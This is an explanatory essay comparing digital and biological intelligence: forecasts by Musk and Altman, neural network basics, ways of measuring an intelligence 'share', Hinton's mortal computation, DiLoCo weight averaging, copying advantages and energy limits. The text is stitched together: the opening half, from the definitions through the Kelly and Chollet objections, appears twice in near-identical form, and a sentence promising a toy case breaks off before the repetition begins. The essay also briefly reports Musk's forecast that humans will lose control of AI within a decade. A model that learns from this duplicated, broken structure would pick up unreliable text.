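# Whether most future intelligence will be digital, and what that would leave for human thinking

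## What it would mean for most intelligence to be digital

Digital intelligence is the problem-solving ability of software, whether or not the software is conscious. Biological intelligence is the problem-solving ability of living brains, which in this debate nearly always means human brains. Several leaders of AI companies expect the total amount of digital intelligence to exceed the biological total within a few years, and then to keep growing until people do only a small fraction of the world's thinking.

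Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said at the Milken Institute's Global Conference in Los Angeles on 6 May 2024 that the share of intelligence that is biological shrinks every month and will eventually fall below 1%. People could then serve as a "backstop", he said, according to a Euronews report carried by Nordot. He gave no date and, according to Axios in *Musk: SpaceX, Starlink use "basically" no AI*, did not know what role humans would play in such a world. He said the same evening that AI had been "terrible" at answering his questions about rocket engines and electrochemistry. In December 2026 he said a backstop might matter because people have shown that they are reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has yet to do so, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported in *Musk Says Superintelligence Will Far Exceed Humans*.

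At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, said that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. By superintelligence he meant a system that could run a major company better than any executive, or outdo the top scientists at research. "If we are right", he said, more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centers than outside them by the end of 2028, New Kerala reported. He acknowledged that the projections could be wrong, according to Outlook Business. He was still using the late-2028 date in Washington a month later, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*.

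Musk's forecast requires far more digital intelligence than Altman's. If D is the digital total and B is the biological total, measured on any common scale, the biological share is B / (D + B). Altman's forecast requires only that D exceed B, although strictly his "outside" also includes phones and laptops. Musk's requires D to exceed 99 times B, which puts the biological share below 1%. If B stood still and D doubled every year, getting from parity, where digital systems match all humans combined, to Musk's 1% would take about 6.6 years. If D tripled every year, it would take a little over four. So anyone who accepts Altman's date and expects fast growth to continue is also committed to something like Musk's figure in the 2030s.

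Musk's dates for parity have moved later. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 he expected AI to match any single human within a year or two and all humans combined about three years after that, which points to 2028 or 2029. In January 2026 he was "confident" of 2030, according to Fortune (2026). A month later he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "maybe" five or six years, according to Patel's published transcript. His estimate slipped by about three years in sixteen months, which supports the caution in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) that his forecasts are often too early.

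### Where the idea comes from

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, applied Darwin's new theory to machines in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, which he signed Cellarius. He described machines as a kind of mechanical life that was still evolving, and suggested that they might one day replace humans as the dominant species. He later used the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could overtake humans. Because designing machines is itself intellectual work, a machine that beat every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then made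 the claim about total intelligence from which Musk's percentage descends. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast that the nonbiological intelligence created in the year 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of his own day.

### How the systems work

The systems behind the current forecasts are neural networks, which are very large webs of simple arithmetic. Each unit in the web takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a number of its own, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to the next units:

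output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights, the numbers that hold what the network has learned. Training means finding good weights. The network predicts the next word in a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over trillions of words. In Rev's March 2026 transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman compares training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education. A huge number of chips run for weeks or months and produce "a file of numbers".

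Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using that file to answer a question. Altman compares it to an educated adult solving a physics problem. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can share the same weights, much as many people can open the same document.

Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, floating point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A network needs roughly two operations per weight to produce one token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word long. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so one H100 could in principle produce 5,000 tokens a second, spread over many copies of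 the model. Real systems are slower, mostly because moving the weights in and out of memory takes time.

### Five things a share could measure

Neither Musk nor Altman specified in their remarks how to measure intelligence. There are at least five possible measures: computing power, cognitive work, the number of minds, the ability of the best single mind, and the decisions that humans and machines each control.

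Computing power is the easiest to count, at least on the digital side (estimates for the brain differ enormously). Musk seems to have something like it in mind. He asked Patel how many "petawatts of intelligence" would be silicon and how many biological, a petawatt being 10¹⁵ watts. Counting intelligence literally in watts gives odd results. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion of them draw some 160 gigawatts. Biology's share would drop below 1% only once AI drew about 16 terawatts, which is most of the energy the world now uses from all sources. In the same interview, though, Musk talked about launching hundreds of terawatts of AI satellites a year from the moon.

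Watts and FLOP/s are imperfect measures of thinking because the same chips can yield very different amounts of it. Altman said in March 2026 that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in the 16 months between OpenAI's first reasoning model and its latest one. If so, a given budget came to buy about a thousand times as much thinking on such problems, and counting chips would not have shown most of that change.

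Cognitive work is useful mental work, measured by how many people it would take to do the same. This is closer to what most people care about, but harder to observe. Token totals are an unreliable measure of it because a token of idle chat counts the same as a token of a working proof. According to remarks by Altman reported in The American Bazaar, the world average had reached about 100,000 tokens per person a month by June 2026, roughly the length of a novel. The heaviest user at OpenAI went through 100 billion a month, a million times the average, but it would be strange to conclude that this employee got as much useful thinking from AI as a million ordinary users.

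How many minds there are depends on what counts as a mind. Some writers reserve "digital mind" for a computer system that has subjective experience, and nobody knows whether any such system exists. Others require only the outward traits of a mind, such as holding a conversation or pursuing a goal. Even then, one has to decide whether a million copies of a model with the same weights are a million minds or one.

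Comparing the best single minds gives a ranking, so it can't show what share of intelligence is digital. Altman's definition of superintelligence makes this kind of comparison, between one system and the best executive or the best scientist. Musk's phrase "all humans combined" could mean either one system that can do anything any group of people can do, or a great many systems whose total output exceeds ours.

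Altman and Musk disagree about whether humans would keep control over decisions. Altman said in March that an organization would still need a person to "stand behind decisions", even if that person spent the day supervising AI and could no longer do the job without it. In that case, humans might do a tiny fraction of the thinking and still have the final say on everything. Musk told Patel that it is hard to imagine people with 1% of the combined intelligence being in charge of the rest, and by July 2026 he expected humans to lose control within ten years, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*. Musk treats control as a consequence of the other measures, while Altman treats it as a separate question. The definitions alone are not enough to tell which of them is right.

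Chess shows how widely the measures can differ. In a hall with a million novices and one grandmaster, the novices have practically all the brains and will finish far more games in an afternoon. But if they vote on each move in a single game against the grandmaster, they will almost certainly lose, because voting cancels out careless slips but cannot supply a plan that hardly any of the voters can see. Chess ratings give a rough estimate of the gap. A player's expected score against someone rated d points higher is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). For a novice rated 800 against a grandmaster rated 2,500, that is about one point in 18,000 games, though the formula is shaky at such distances. A million novices each playing the grandmaster separately would score around 56 points in total, and adding another million would not improve the best move in the hall.

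However, the definition of cognitive work has to include the word "useful", because without it, digital systems passed humanity decades ago and hardly anyone noticed. If a person needs five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, a city of a million people could do about 3,300 such multiplications a second. An ordinary phone's processor can do more than a billion. By this naive count, the phone performs the mental labor of 300 billion people, but it doesn't decide anything, including which numbers to multiply.

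### Whether intelligence can be added up at all

Some critics think the exercise rests on a mistake. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. His best evidence is that zoologists have no way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, which they should be able to do if there were one scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could, but it is unintelligent in most other respects. Kelly says human minds and machines are also bundles of uneven abilities. A calculator, for example, is already far better than people at arithmetic.

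In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet points out that skill at a task proves little about a system's intelligence, since a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it had. If he is right, adding up the intelligence of many systems makes no more sense than adding up the fuel economy of a thousand cars, which still get 50 miles to the gallon together if each gets 50 alone.

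I think a toy case shows that the objection is sound as far as it goes.

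## What it would mean for most intelligence to be digital

Digital intelligence is the problem-solving ability of software running on computer chips, whether or not the software is conscious. Biological intelligence is the problem-solving ability of living brains, which in this debate nearly always means human brains. Several leaders of AI companies expect the total amount of digital intelligence to exceed the biological total within a few years, and then to keep growing until people do only a small fraction of the world's thinking.

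Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told the Milken Institute's Global Conference in Los Angeles on 6 May 2024 that the biological share of intelligence shrinks every month and will eventually fall below 1%. People could then serve as a "backstop", according to a Euronews report carried by Nordot. Musk gave no date, and he did not know what role humans would play in such a world, according to Axios, in *Musk: SpaceX, Starlink use "basically" no AI*. He said the same evening that AI had been "terrible" at answering his questions about rocket engines and electrochemistry. In December 2026 he said a backstop might matter because people have shown that they are reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has yet to do so, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported in *Musk Says Superintelligence Will Far Exceed Humans*.

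Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. "If we are right", he said, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them by the end of 2028, New Kerala reported. By superintelligence he meant a system that could run a major company better than any executive, or do better research than the top scientists. He granted that the projections could be wrong, Outlook Business noted. He was still using the late-2028 date in Washington a month later, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*.

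Musk's forecast requires far more digital intelligence than Altman's. Altman's requires only that digital intelligence exceed the biological total, though strictly his "outside" also includes phones and laptops. Musk's requires digital intelligence to exceed 99 times the biological total, which would leave the biological share below 1%. If biological intelligence stayed constant, going from parity to Musk's 1% would take about 6.6 years with digital intelligence doubling every year, or a little over four with it tripling. Anyone who accepts Altman's date and expects growth to stay that fast should therefore also expect something like Musk's figure in the 2030s.

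Musk's own dates for parity have moved later. In October 2024 he expected AI to match any single human within a year or two and all humans combined about three years after that, Fortune (2024) reported, which points to 2028 or 2029. In January 2026 he was "confident" of 2030, according to Fortune (2026). A month later he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in a published interview, that it would take "maybe" five or six years. This slip of about three years in sixteen months supports the caution in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) that his forecasts often run early.

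### Where the idea comes from

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. He applied Darwin's new theory to machines, described them as evolving mechanical life, and suggested that they might one day replace humans as the dominant species. He later used the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how machines might surpass humans. A machine that beat every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself intellectual work, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that the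 nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, quotes a message in which Kurzweil said he was still "comfortable" with 2029 as the date for machines to match the human neocortex.

### How the systems work

The systems behind the current forecasts are neural networks, which are very large webs of simple arithmetic. Each unit in the web takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a number of its own, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to the next units:

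output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights, the numbers that store what the network has learned. Training is the process of finding good weights. The network predicts the next word in a piece of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats across trillions of words. In Rev's March 2026 transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman compares training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education. A huge number of chips run for weeks or months to produce "a file of numbers".

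Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using that file to answer a question. Altman compares it to an educated adult solving a physics problem. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can share the same weights, much as many people can open the same document.

Engineers measure computing speed in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation adds or multiplies two decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents. A network needs roughly two operations per weight to produce one token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word long. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so one H100 has enough computing power in principle to produce 5,000 tokens a second, shared among many copies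 of the model. Real systems are slower, mostly because moving the weights in and out of memory takes time.

### Five things a share could measure

On stage, neither Musk nor Altman named a unit for measuring intelligence. At least five are possible: computing power, cognitive work, the number of minds, the ability of the best single mind, and the decisions humans and machines each control.

Computing power is the easiest to count, at least on the digital side (estimates for the brain differ enormously). Musk seems to have something like it in mind. He asked Patel how many "petawatts of intelligence" would be silicon and how many biological, a petawatt being 10¹⁵ watts. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion draw about 160 gigawatts. Taking watts literally as the measure gives the odd result that biology's share would fall below 1% only once AI drew about 16 terawatts, which is most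 of the energy the world now uses from all sources. But in the same interview, Musk talked about launching hundreds of terawatts of AI satellites a year from the moon.

Watts and FLOP/s are imperfect measures of thinking because the same chips can yield very different amounts of it. Altman said in March 2026 that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in the 16 months between OpenAI's first reasoning model and its latest one. If so, the same budget now buys about a thousand times as much thinking on such problems, and counting chips would have missed most of that increase.

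Cognitive work is useful mental work, measured by how many people it would take to do the same. This is closer to what most people care about, but harder to observe. Token counts are a poor substitute because a token of idle chat counts the same as a token of a working proof. By June 2026 the world average had reached about 100,000 tokens per person a month, roughly a novel each, Altman said in remarks reported by The American Bazaar. The heaviest user at OpenAI went through 100 billion a month, a million times the average, but that employee is unlikely to have got as much useful thinking out of the machines as a million ordinary people.

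The number of digital minds depends on how the term is defined. Some writers reserve it for computer systems that have subjective experience, and nobody knows whether any exist. Others count systems that show the outward traits of a mind, such as holding a conversation or pursuing a goal. Even then, the number depends on whether a million copies with the same weights count as a million minds or one.

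Comparing the best single minds produces a ranking, so it can't measure what share of intelligence is digital. Altman's definition of superintelligence makes this kind of comparison, between one system and the best executive or the best scientist. Musk's phrase "all humans combined" could refer to the best single mind or to a total. It could mean one system that can do anything that any group of people can do, or many systems whose combined output exceeds humanity's.

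Altman and Musk disagree about who would control decisions. Altman said in March that an organization would still need a person to "stand behind decisions", even if that person spent the day supervising AI and could no longer do the job without it. On this view, humans might do a tiny fraction of the thinking but keep the final say on everything. Musk told Patel that it is hard to imagine people with 1% of the combined intelligence being in charge of the rest, and by July 2026 he expected them to lose control within ten years, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*. Musk treats control as a consequence of the other measures, while Altman treats it as a separate question, and the definitions alone cannot settle which of them is right.

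Chess shows how much the measures can differ. In a hall with a million novices and one grandmaster, the novices have practically all the brains and will finish far more games in an afternoon. But if they vote on each move in a single game against the grandmaster, they will almost certainly lose, because voting cancels out careless slips but can't supply a plan that hardly any of the voters can see. Chess ratings give a rough estimate of the gap. A player's expected score against someone rated d points higher is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), so a novice rated 800 would score about one point in 18,000 games against a grandmaster rated 2,500, though the formula is unreliable at such distances. At that rate, a million novices playing the grandmaster in separate games would score about 56 points in total. Adding another million novices would barely improve the best move in the hall.

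The definition of cognitive work has to include the word "useful", because without it, digital systems passed humanity decades ago and hardly anyone noticed. An ordinary phone's processor can multiply more than a billion pairs of ten-digit numbers a second. If a person needs five minutes to do one such multiplication on paper, then by a naive count the phone performs the mental labor of 300 billion people, even though it doesn't decide anything, including which numbers to multiply.

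### Whether intelligence can be added up at all

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is not a single dimension. His best evidence is that zoologists have no way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, as they should be able to if there were one scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is unintelligent in most other respects. Kelly says human minds and machines are also mixtures of strong and weak abilities, and that a calculator already far exceeds people at arithmetic.

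In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet points out that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it had. If he is right, adding up intelligence makes no more sense than adding up fuel economy, since a thousand cars that each get 50 miles to the gallon still get 50 together.

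The objection is strong against any single total of intelligence. Suppose that only two abilities exist, arithmetic and judgment, and that machines score 1,000 and 1 on them while humans score 1 and 100. If the scores are simply added, machines hold 91% of all intelligence. If arithmetic counts for a thousandth as much, because it is now so readily available, the machines' share falls to 2%, even though neither the machines nor the humans have changed.

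Economists face the same problem when they add haircuts to steel, and they weight each by its price. But if AI work became a thousand times cheaper and people bought a hundred times more of it, spending on it would fall by nine-tenths even as the amount of thinking rose sharply. Altman made a similar point about the whole economy in March, saying he could imagine a boom in which life keeps improving while GDP, as statisticians now measure it, falls.

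Kelly also predicted that no one machine would do everything better than people, because engineers cannot optimize every dimension at once. The prediction could still hold, but the reasoning looks weaker than it did in 2017, because AI systems have so far become broader and more skilled at the same time. Altman told the India summit that they had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics and deriving new results in theoretical physics, and OpenAI sells general-purpose models that also write software.

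The best reply to Kelly and Chollet is to drop the single total and test each measure in its own unit. Researchers can count chips, time people and machines on the same tasks, pit the best people against the best machines, and see who can overrule whom. The number of minds is the only measure that can't be tested this way, because people disagree about what to count. Judging by his use of petawatts, Musk's 1% is then mainly a claim about computing power. Altman's "intellectual capacity" could mean computing power or cognitive work, so his forecast for 2028 could prove true by one measure but not the other.

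## Why digital systems can multiply faster than brains

A neural network stores what it has learned as a list of numbers that any suitable chip can run, while a person's learning stays in one brain. This is the main reason to expect digital intelligence to grow faster than biological intelligence.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, calls the brain's way of working "mortal" computation. According to his abstract for a May 2023 lecture, posted on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) page, digital computers need precisely made parts and a lot of energy, but this allows two separate machines to do exactly the same computation. A machine that learns could instead use the quirks of its own hardware and run on very little power, but its knowledge would be lost when that hardware died.

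In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said that seeing every connection strength in someone else's brain would not help him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and are connected differently. With a digital network, engineers can load the stored connection strengths onto new computers if a fire destroys the old ones, and get the same system back. Hinton calls this immortality, though it lasts only as long as somebody keeps the file and can build hardware to run it.

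*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) formally distinguishes mortal from immortal computation. A computation is immortal if it uses only steps from a fixed set of reference operations, and mortal otherwise. On an ordinary chip, the reference set is the instruction set, the published list of operations that every chip of that type can perform. Programmers can ignore tiny differences between chips because they write for this list rather than for an individual chip, but nobody has such a list for brains.

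### How copies pool what they learn

Because the copies of a model start with identical weights, they can also combine what they learn. Suppose that one weight in a network is 2.40. Engineers make two copies and train one on chemistry papers and the other on French law. The chemistry copy ends up with 2.50 for that weight and the law copy with 2.38. The changes are +0.10 and −0.02, which average +0.04, so both copies now take the value 2.44 and carry on from there. The same thing happens to every other weight at once. For N copies that start from weights θ, where copy i ends at θᵢ, the rule is

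new θ = θ + (1/N) × [(θ₁ − θ) + (θ₂ − θ) + … + (θ_N − θ)]

In the standard method of training on many chips, copies of the model average their proposed changes after every step, which requires very fast links between them. DiLoCo, a method from Google, lets each copy take many steps alone before sharing its total change. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each copy trains on its own data, the system averages the changes, and a second optimizer applies the average before every copy restarts from the new weights. That optimizer often uses momentum, which carries forward some of the direction of earlier updates. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces DiLoCo's approach to federated learning, in which phones and other devices train a shared model without sending their private data to a central server.

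The method works over long distances. *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that trained models of up to 7 billion weights across as many as five sites on different continents. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that performance also holds up when each copy trains on a different mix of material, as in Hinton's picture of thousands of copies reading different parts of the internet.

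Researchers disagree about how much is lost in merging. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* treats poorer merging as a consequence of communicating less often, while *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites results in which methods that communicate less often beat the standard one in some settings and improve as models get larger. In either case, averaging dilutes what only a few copies learn. If one copy in a thousand comes across a rare fact and the other 999 learn nothing about it, the average moves the weights only a thousandth as far as that copy's own update would have. A larger update step can make up for some of this, but a thousand copies don't simply learn a thousand times as much as one.

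Averaging also requires the copies to be built alike, since each weight has to play the same role in every copy. Two different models can't merge this way, and neither can two brains. One model can still learn by imitating the other's answers, which is roughly how Hinton thinks knowledge would have to pass between mortal machines, and he calls this "a slow and painful process".

### A hundred bits against a trillion

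Hinton estimates that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information and that people talking convey about 10 bits a second. Copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their weights, he said in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. At 10 bits a second, a person would need to talk for about 3,200 years to convey that much.

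One exchange therefore carries ten billion times as many bits as one sentence, but Hinton's figures for the advantage vary widely. He told Bartlett that the machines were "billions of times" better than people at sharing information. The abstract on the University of Bristol's page for the *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which he gave two weeks earlier, gives the figure as "millions of times". The difference matters less than it seems, because raw bits are a poor measure of knowledge.

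Most of the trillion bits are tiny adjustments to weights, and many are unnecessary. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites training runs that still worked with up to 500 times less communication. A human sentence can convey a lot in very few bits because it draws on what the listener already knows. For example, "The bridge is closed" can change how a whole town travels. A comparison of two people talking also leaves out books, which one person can write and a million can read.

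The comparison also applies to training rather than everyday use. Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, so a million copies answering questions don't learn from one another's conversations until the developers train a new version. *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, a March 2026 Microsoft Research podcast, contrasts language models with the brain, which learns continuously. Copies that work together on a task mostly communicate in text, as people do, but they read and write it much faster.

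In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton argues that chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini could learn thousands of times more than any one person because thousands of copies can study thousands of datasets and pool what they learn. A university's students cannot combine their knowledge this way. The advantage is large even if Hinton's ratio greatly overstates it, but it mainly affects how much each new model knows at release.

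### Speed, memory and the time to make another worker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds, five of them in hardware, in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. A single thought may take a computer far more steps, though, so this doesn't mean a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person. Because neurons are so slow, the brain has to do nearly everything in parallel. Bostrom estimates that it can fit at most about a hundred sequential steps into anything it does in under a second.

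Nerve signals travel at most 120 meters a second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. If a signal has to cross a system and return within a hundredth of a second, a brain can be at most about 60 centimeters across, whereas an electronic system could be about 1,000 kilometers across. In practice, the amount of data the links can carry often limits electronic systems more than the speed of light does, so engineers developed methods like DiLoCo to send less data.

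Memory is harder to compare. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. But the brain estimate covers only what people learn and retain. The brain has some 100 trillion connections, about a hundred times the model's number of weights, so people may not live long enough to use all its capacity.

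Brains tire within hours and decline within decades. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) argues that thinking uses up the brain's physical structure, while silicon and copper barely wear during computation. Machines do break, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) notes that one failed group of machines can stall an entire training run when all the groups have to stay synchronized. But engineers can restart the run from saved weights, while nobody can restore a dead person's mind from a saved copy.

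The biggest difference is the time it takes to make one more worker. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) writes that a human worker takes nine months of pregnancy and then two to three decades to become productive, depending on the job. He puts the cost of raising an American child to 18 at between $216,000 and $252,000. Sending a two-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes under three minutes, about one four-millionth of twenty years.

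A developer needs to train a model only once, and every later copy starts with everything the model learned, while each human child has to learn from the beginning. Hardware then limits the number of copies, as Sotala points out, because each running copy needs its share of chips and electricity. Digital intelligence can therefore multiply about as fast as companies can build and power data centers, which is much slower than copying a file but doesn't require the years a child takes to grow up.

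More copies don't always mean faster results. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction f of a job can be split among n workers, the job gets done 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. With 95% of the work divisible and a thousand copies, the job gets done only about 20 times faster, because the other 5% must be done in order. A thousand copies do better on a thousand separate jobs, such as answering customers or checking different programs for bugs.

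The rest of Bostrom's list concerns software. Developers can edit a digital mind, add new parts to it and test the changes on copies. Sotala imagines running thousands or millions of altered versions and deleting those that turn out worse. This would be impossible with brains, and monstrous if the copies could suffer. Better software can also let the same chips do more thinking. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

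Bostrom also expects copies with a common goal, which he calls a "copy clan", to avoid much of the friction of human organizations. But members of a clan are likely to share the same blind spots. If one copy misreads a contract because of a shared blind spot, 10,000 more copies asked to check it may all confidently repeat the mistake. Human committees are slower, but their members are more likely to have different blind spots and so catch each other's mistakes.

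### What brains still do better

Brains learn from far less data than large language models do. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the political scientist Mounk, Hinton pointed out that people live for only about two billion seconds but have around 100 trillion connections in their brains. The largest language models have about a trillion connections and train on trillions of examples. Hinton concludes that brains and models are solving different problems. A brain has many connections but little experience, so it must learn as much as it can from each experience, while a model has to fit a great deal of experience into relatively few connections. This is one reason he suspects that the brain doesn't use backpropagation, the method of working out from a network's errors how to adjust each weight.

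The comparison is loose, because a second of a child's life includes sights, sounds and touch, while a training example may be just one token. But people can learn to write a decent letter without reading millions of books. This ability to learn from less data matters most where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or a newly founded company, and less where a system can make its own examples. Hinton notes that programs like AlphaZero play chess against themselves, and he thinks a system can do something similar in mathematics by making conjectures and trying to prove them.

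A digital system can need more data than a brain and still learn in less time. If it needs a thousand times as much data but processes it ten thousand times as fast, it will finish first. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, observed that a deep learning system could learn to recognize objects in a week, which takes a baby many months, though the skills learned were narrow.

Brains also build and repair themselves. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) describes how living things use energy from their surroundings to grow, maintain and repair their own structure. A brain still needs food, sleep and, for the first couple of decades, a lot of care from other people. A data center depends on technicians and a supply chain that includes some of the most precise factories in the world.

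### What a computation costs in energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 chip draws roughly 700 watts at full load. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, more than half the power humanity was using at the time. He put the brain's power use at 10 watts, so matching its efficiency would take 40 doublings, or about 120 years at one doubling every three years.

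Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, replied that Krauss had the trend wrong. The energy needed for a computation had been halving every 1.57 years, so 40 halvings would take about 63 years. His more important objection was that nobody knows how many operations per second would match a brain. He wrote that assuming a number and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want".

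Any figure for how much less efficient computers are than brains depends mostly on how many operations a second the brain is assumed to perform. Today's H100 chip uses 700 watts for 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Some estimates that Sandberg cites put the brain as low as 10¹³ operations a second, which such chips could match on 7 watts, less than the brain uses. He also cites a median estimate of 10¹⁸, which would take 700 kilowatts. In an earlier piece he used figures as high as 10²⁵ to be safe, which would take 7 terawatts. The highest of these estimates is a trillion times the lowest.

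Physics does set a minimum. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A 20-watt system could therefore erase at most 20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. (Sandberg's figure is more than twice as high because he used too small an energy per bit.)

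Each operation on an H100 uses about 240 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. Even if an operation erases a few hundred bits, the chip still uses around a million times the minimum. Brains may be further from the limit. Sandberg notes that in one simple model of neurons, each spike loses about one bit. At one spike per neuron per second, a brain would lose about 10¹¹ bits a second, which requires a minimum of less than a billionth of a watt. Landauer's limit is therefore a weak reason to expect digital intelligence to stop growing soon. Designs that avoid erasing bits could in principle even get below the limit, although correcting their errors would also take energy.

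Sandberg's best point is that energy per operation may be the wrong thing to compare. A person might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, during which the brain uses about 72,000 joules. A 100-watt computer that takes 100 microseconds uses a hundredth of a joule. Human-like thought is harder than sorting, and for many tasks the brain may still use less energy. But a computer doesn't have to simulate the billions of neurons a person uses to do the same job. The electricity digital systems would need to match all human thinking depends heavily on how often such shortcuts exist.

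### Whether brain-like chips would give up copying

Much of the energy a digital chip uses goes into moving data. Ororbia and Friston report that moving data between a processor and separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing the arithmetic on it. Brains largely avoid this transfer because a synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it.

Analog chips can do something similar. Each weight is the conductance of a tiny component, or how easily current flows through it. Applying an input voltage x across a component with conductance w produces a current of w times x. Joining the outputs on one wire adds the currents, so the chip computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … without fetching any weights from memory. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (2026) says analog computing can cut energy use by orders of magnitude on suitable tasks.

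No two of these components are quite alike. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) explains that a chip's actual weights differ from the intended ones and may then drift, so engineers can't simply train a network once and copy it from chip to chip. Converting signals between analog and digital form can also use more energy than the analog computation itself. In a simulation from *Adaptive Learning Rule for Hardware-based Deep Neural Networks Using Electronic Synapse Devices* (2017), a network that learned on its own imperfect chip stayed between 94% and 95% accurate even when the components varied a lot, while networks trained elsewhere and copied in lost significant accuracy as the variation grew.

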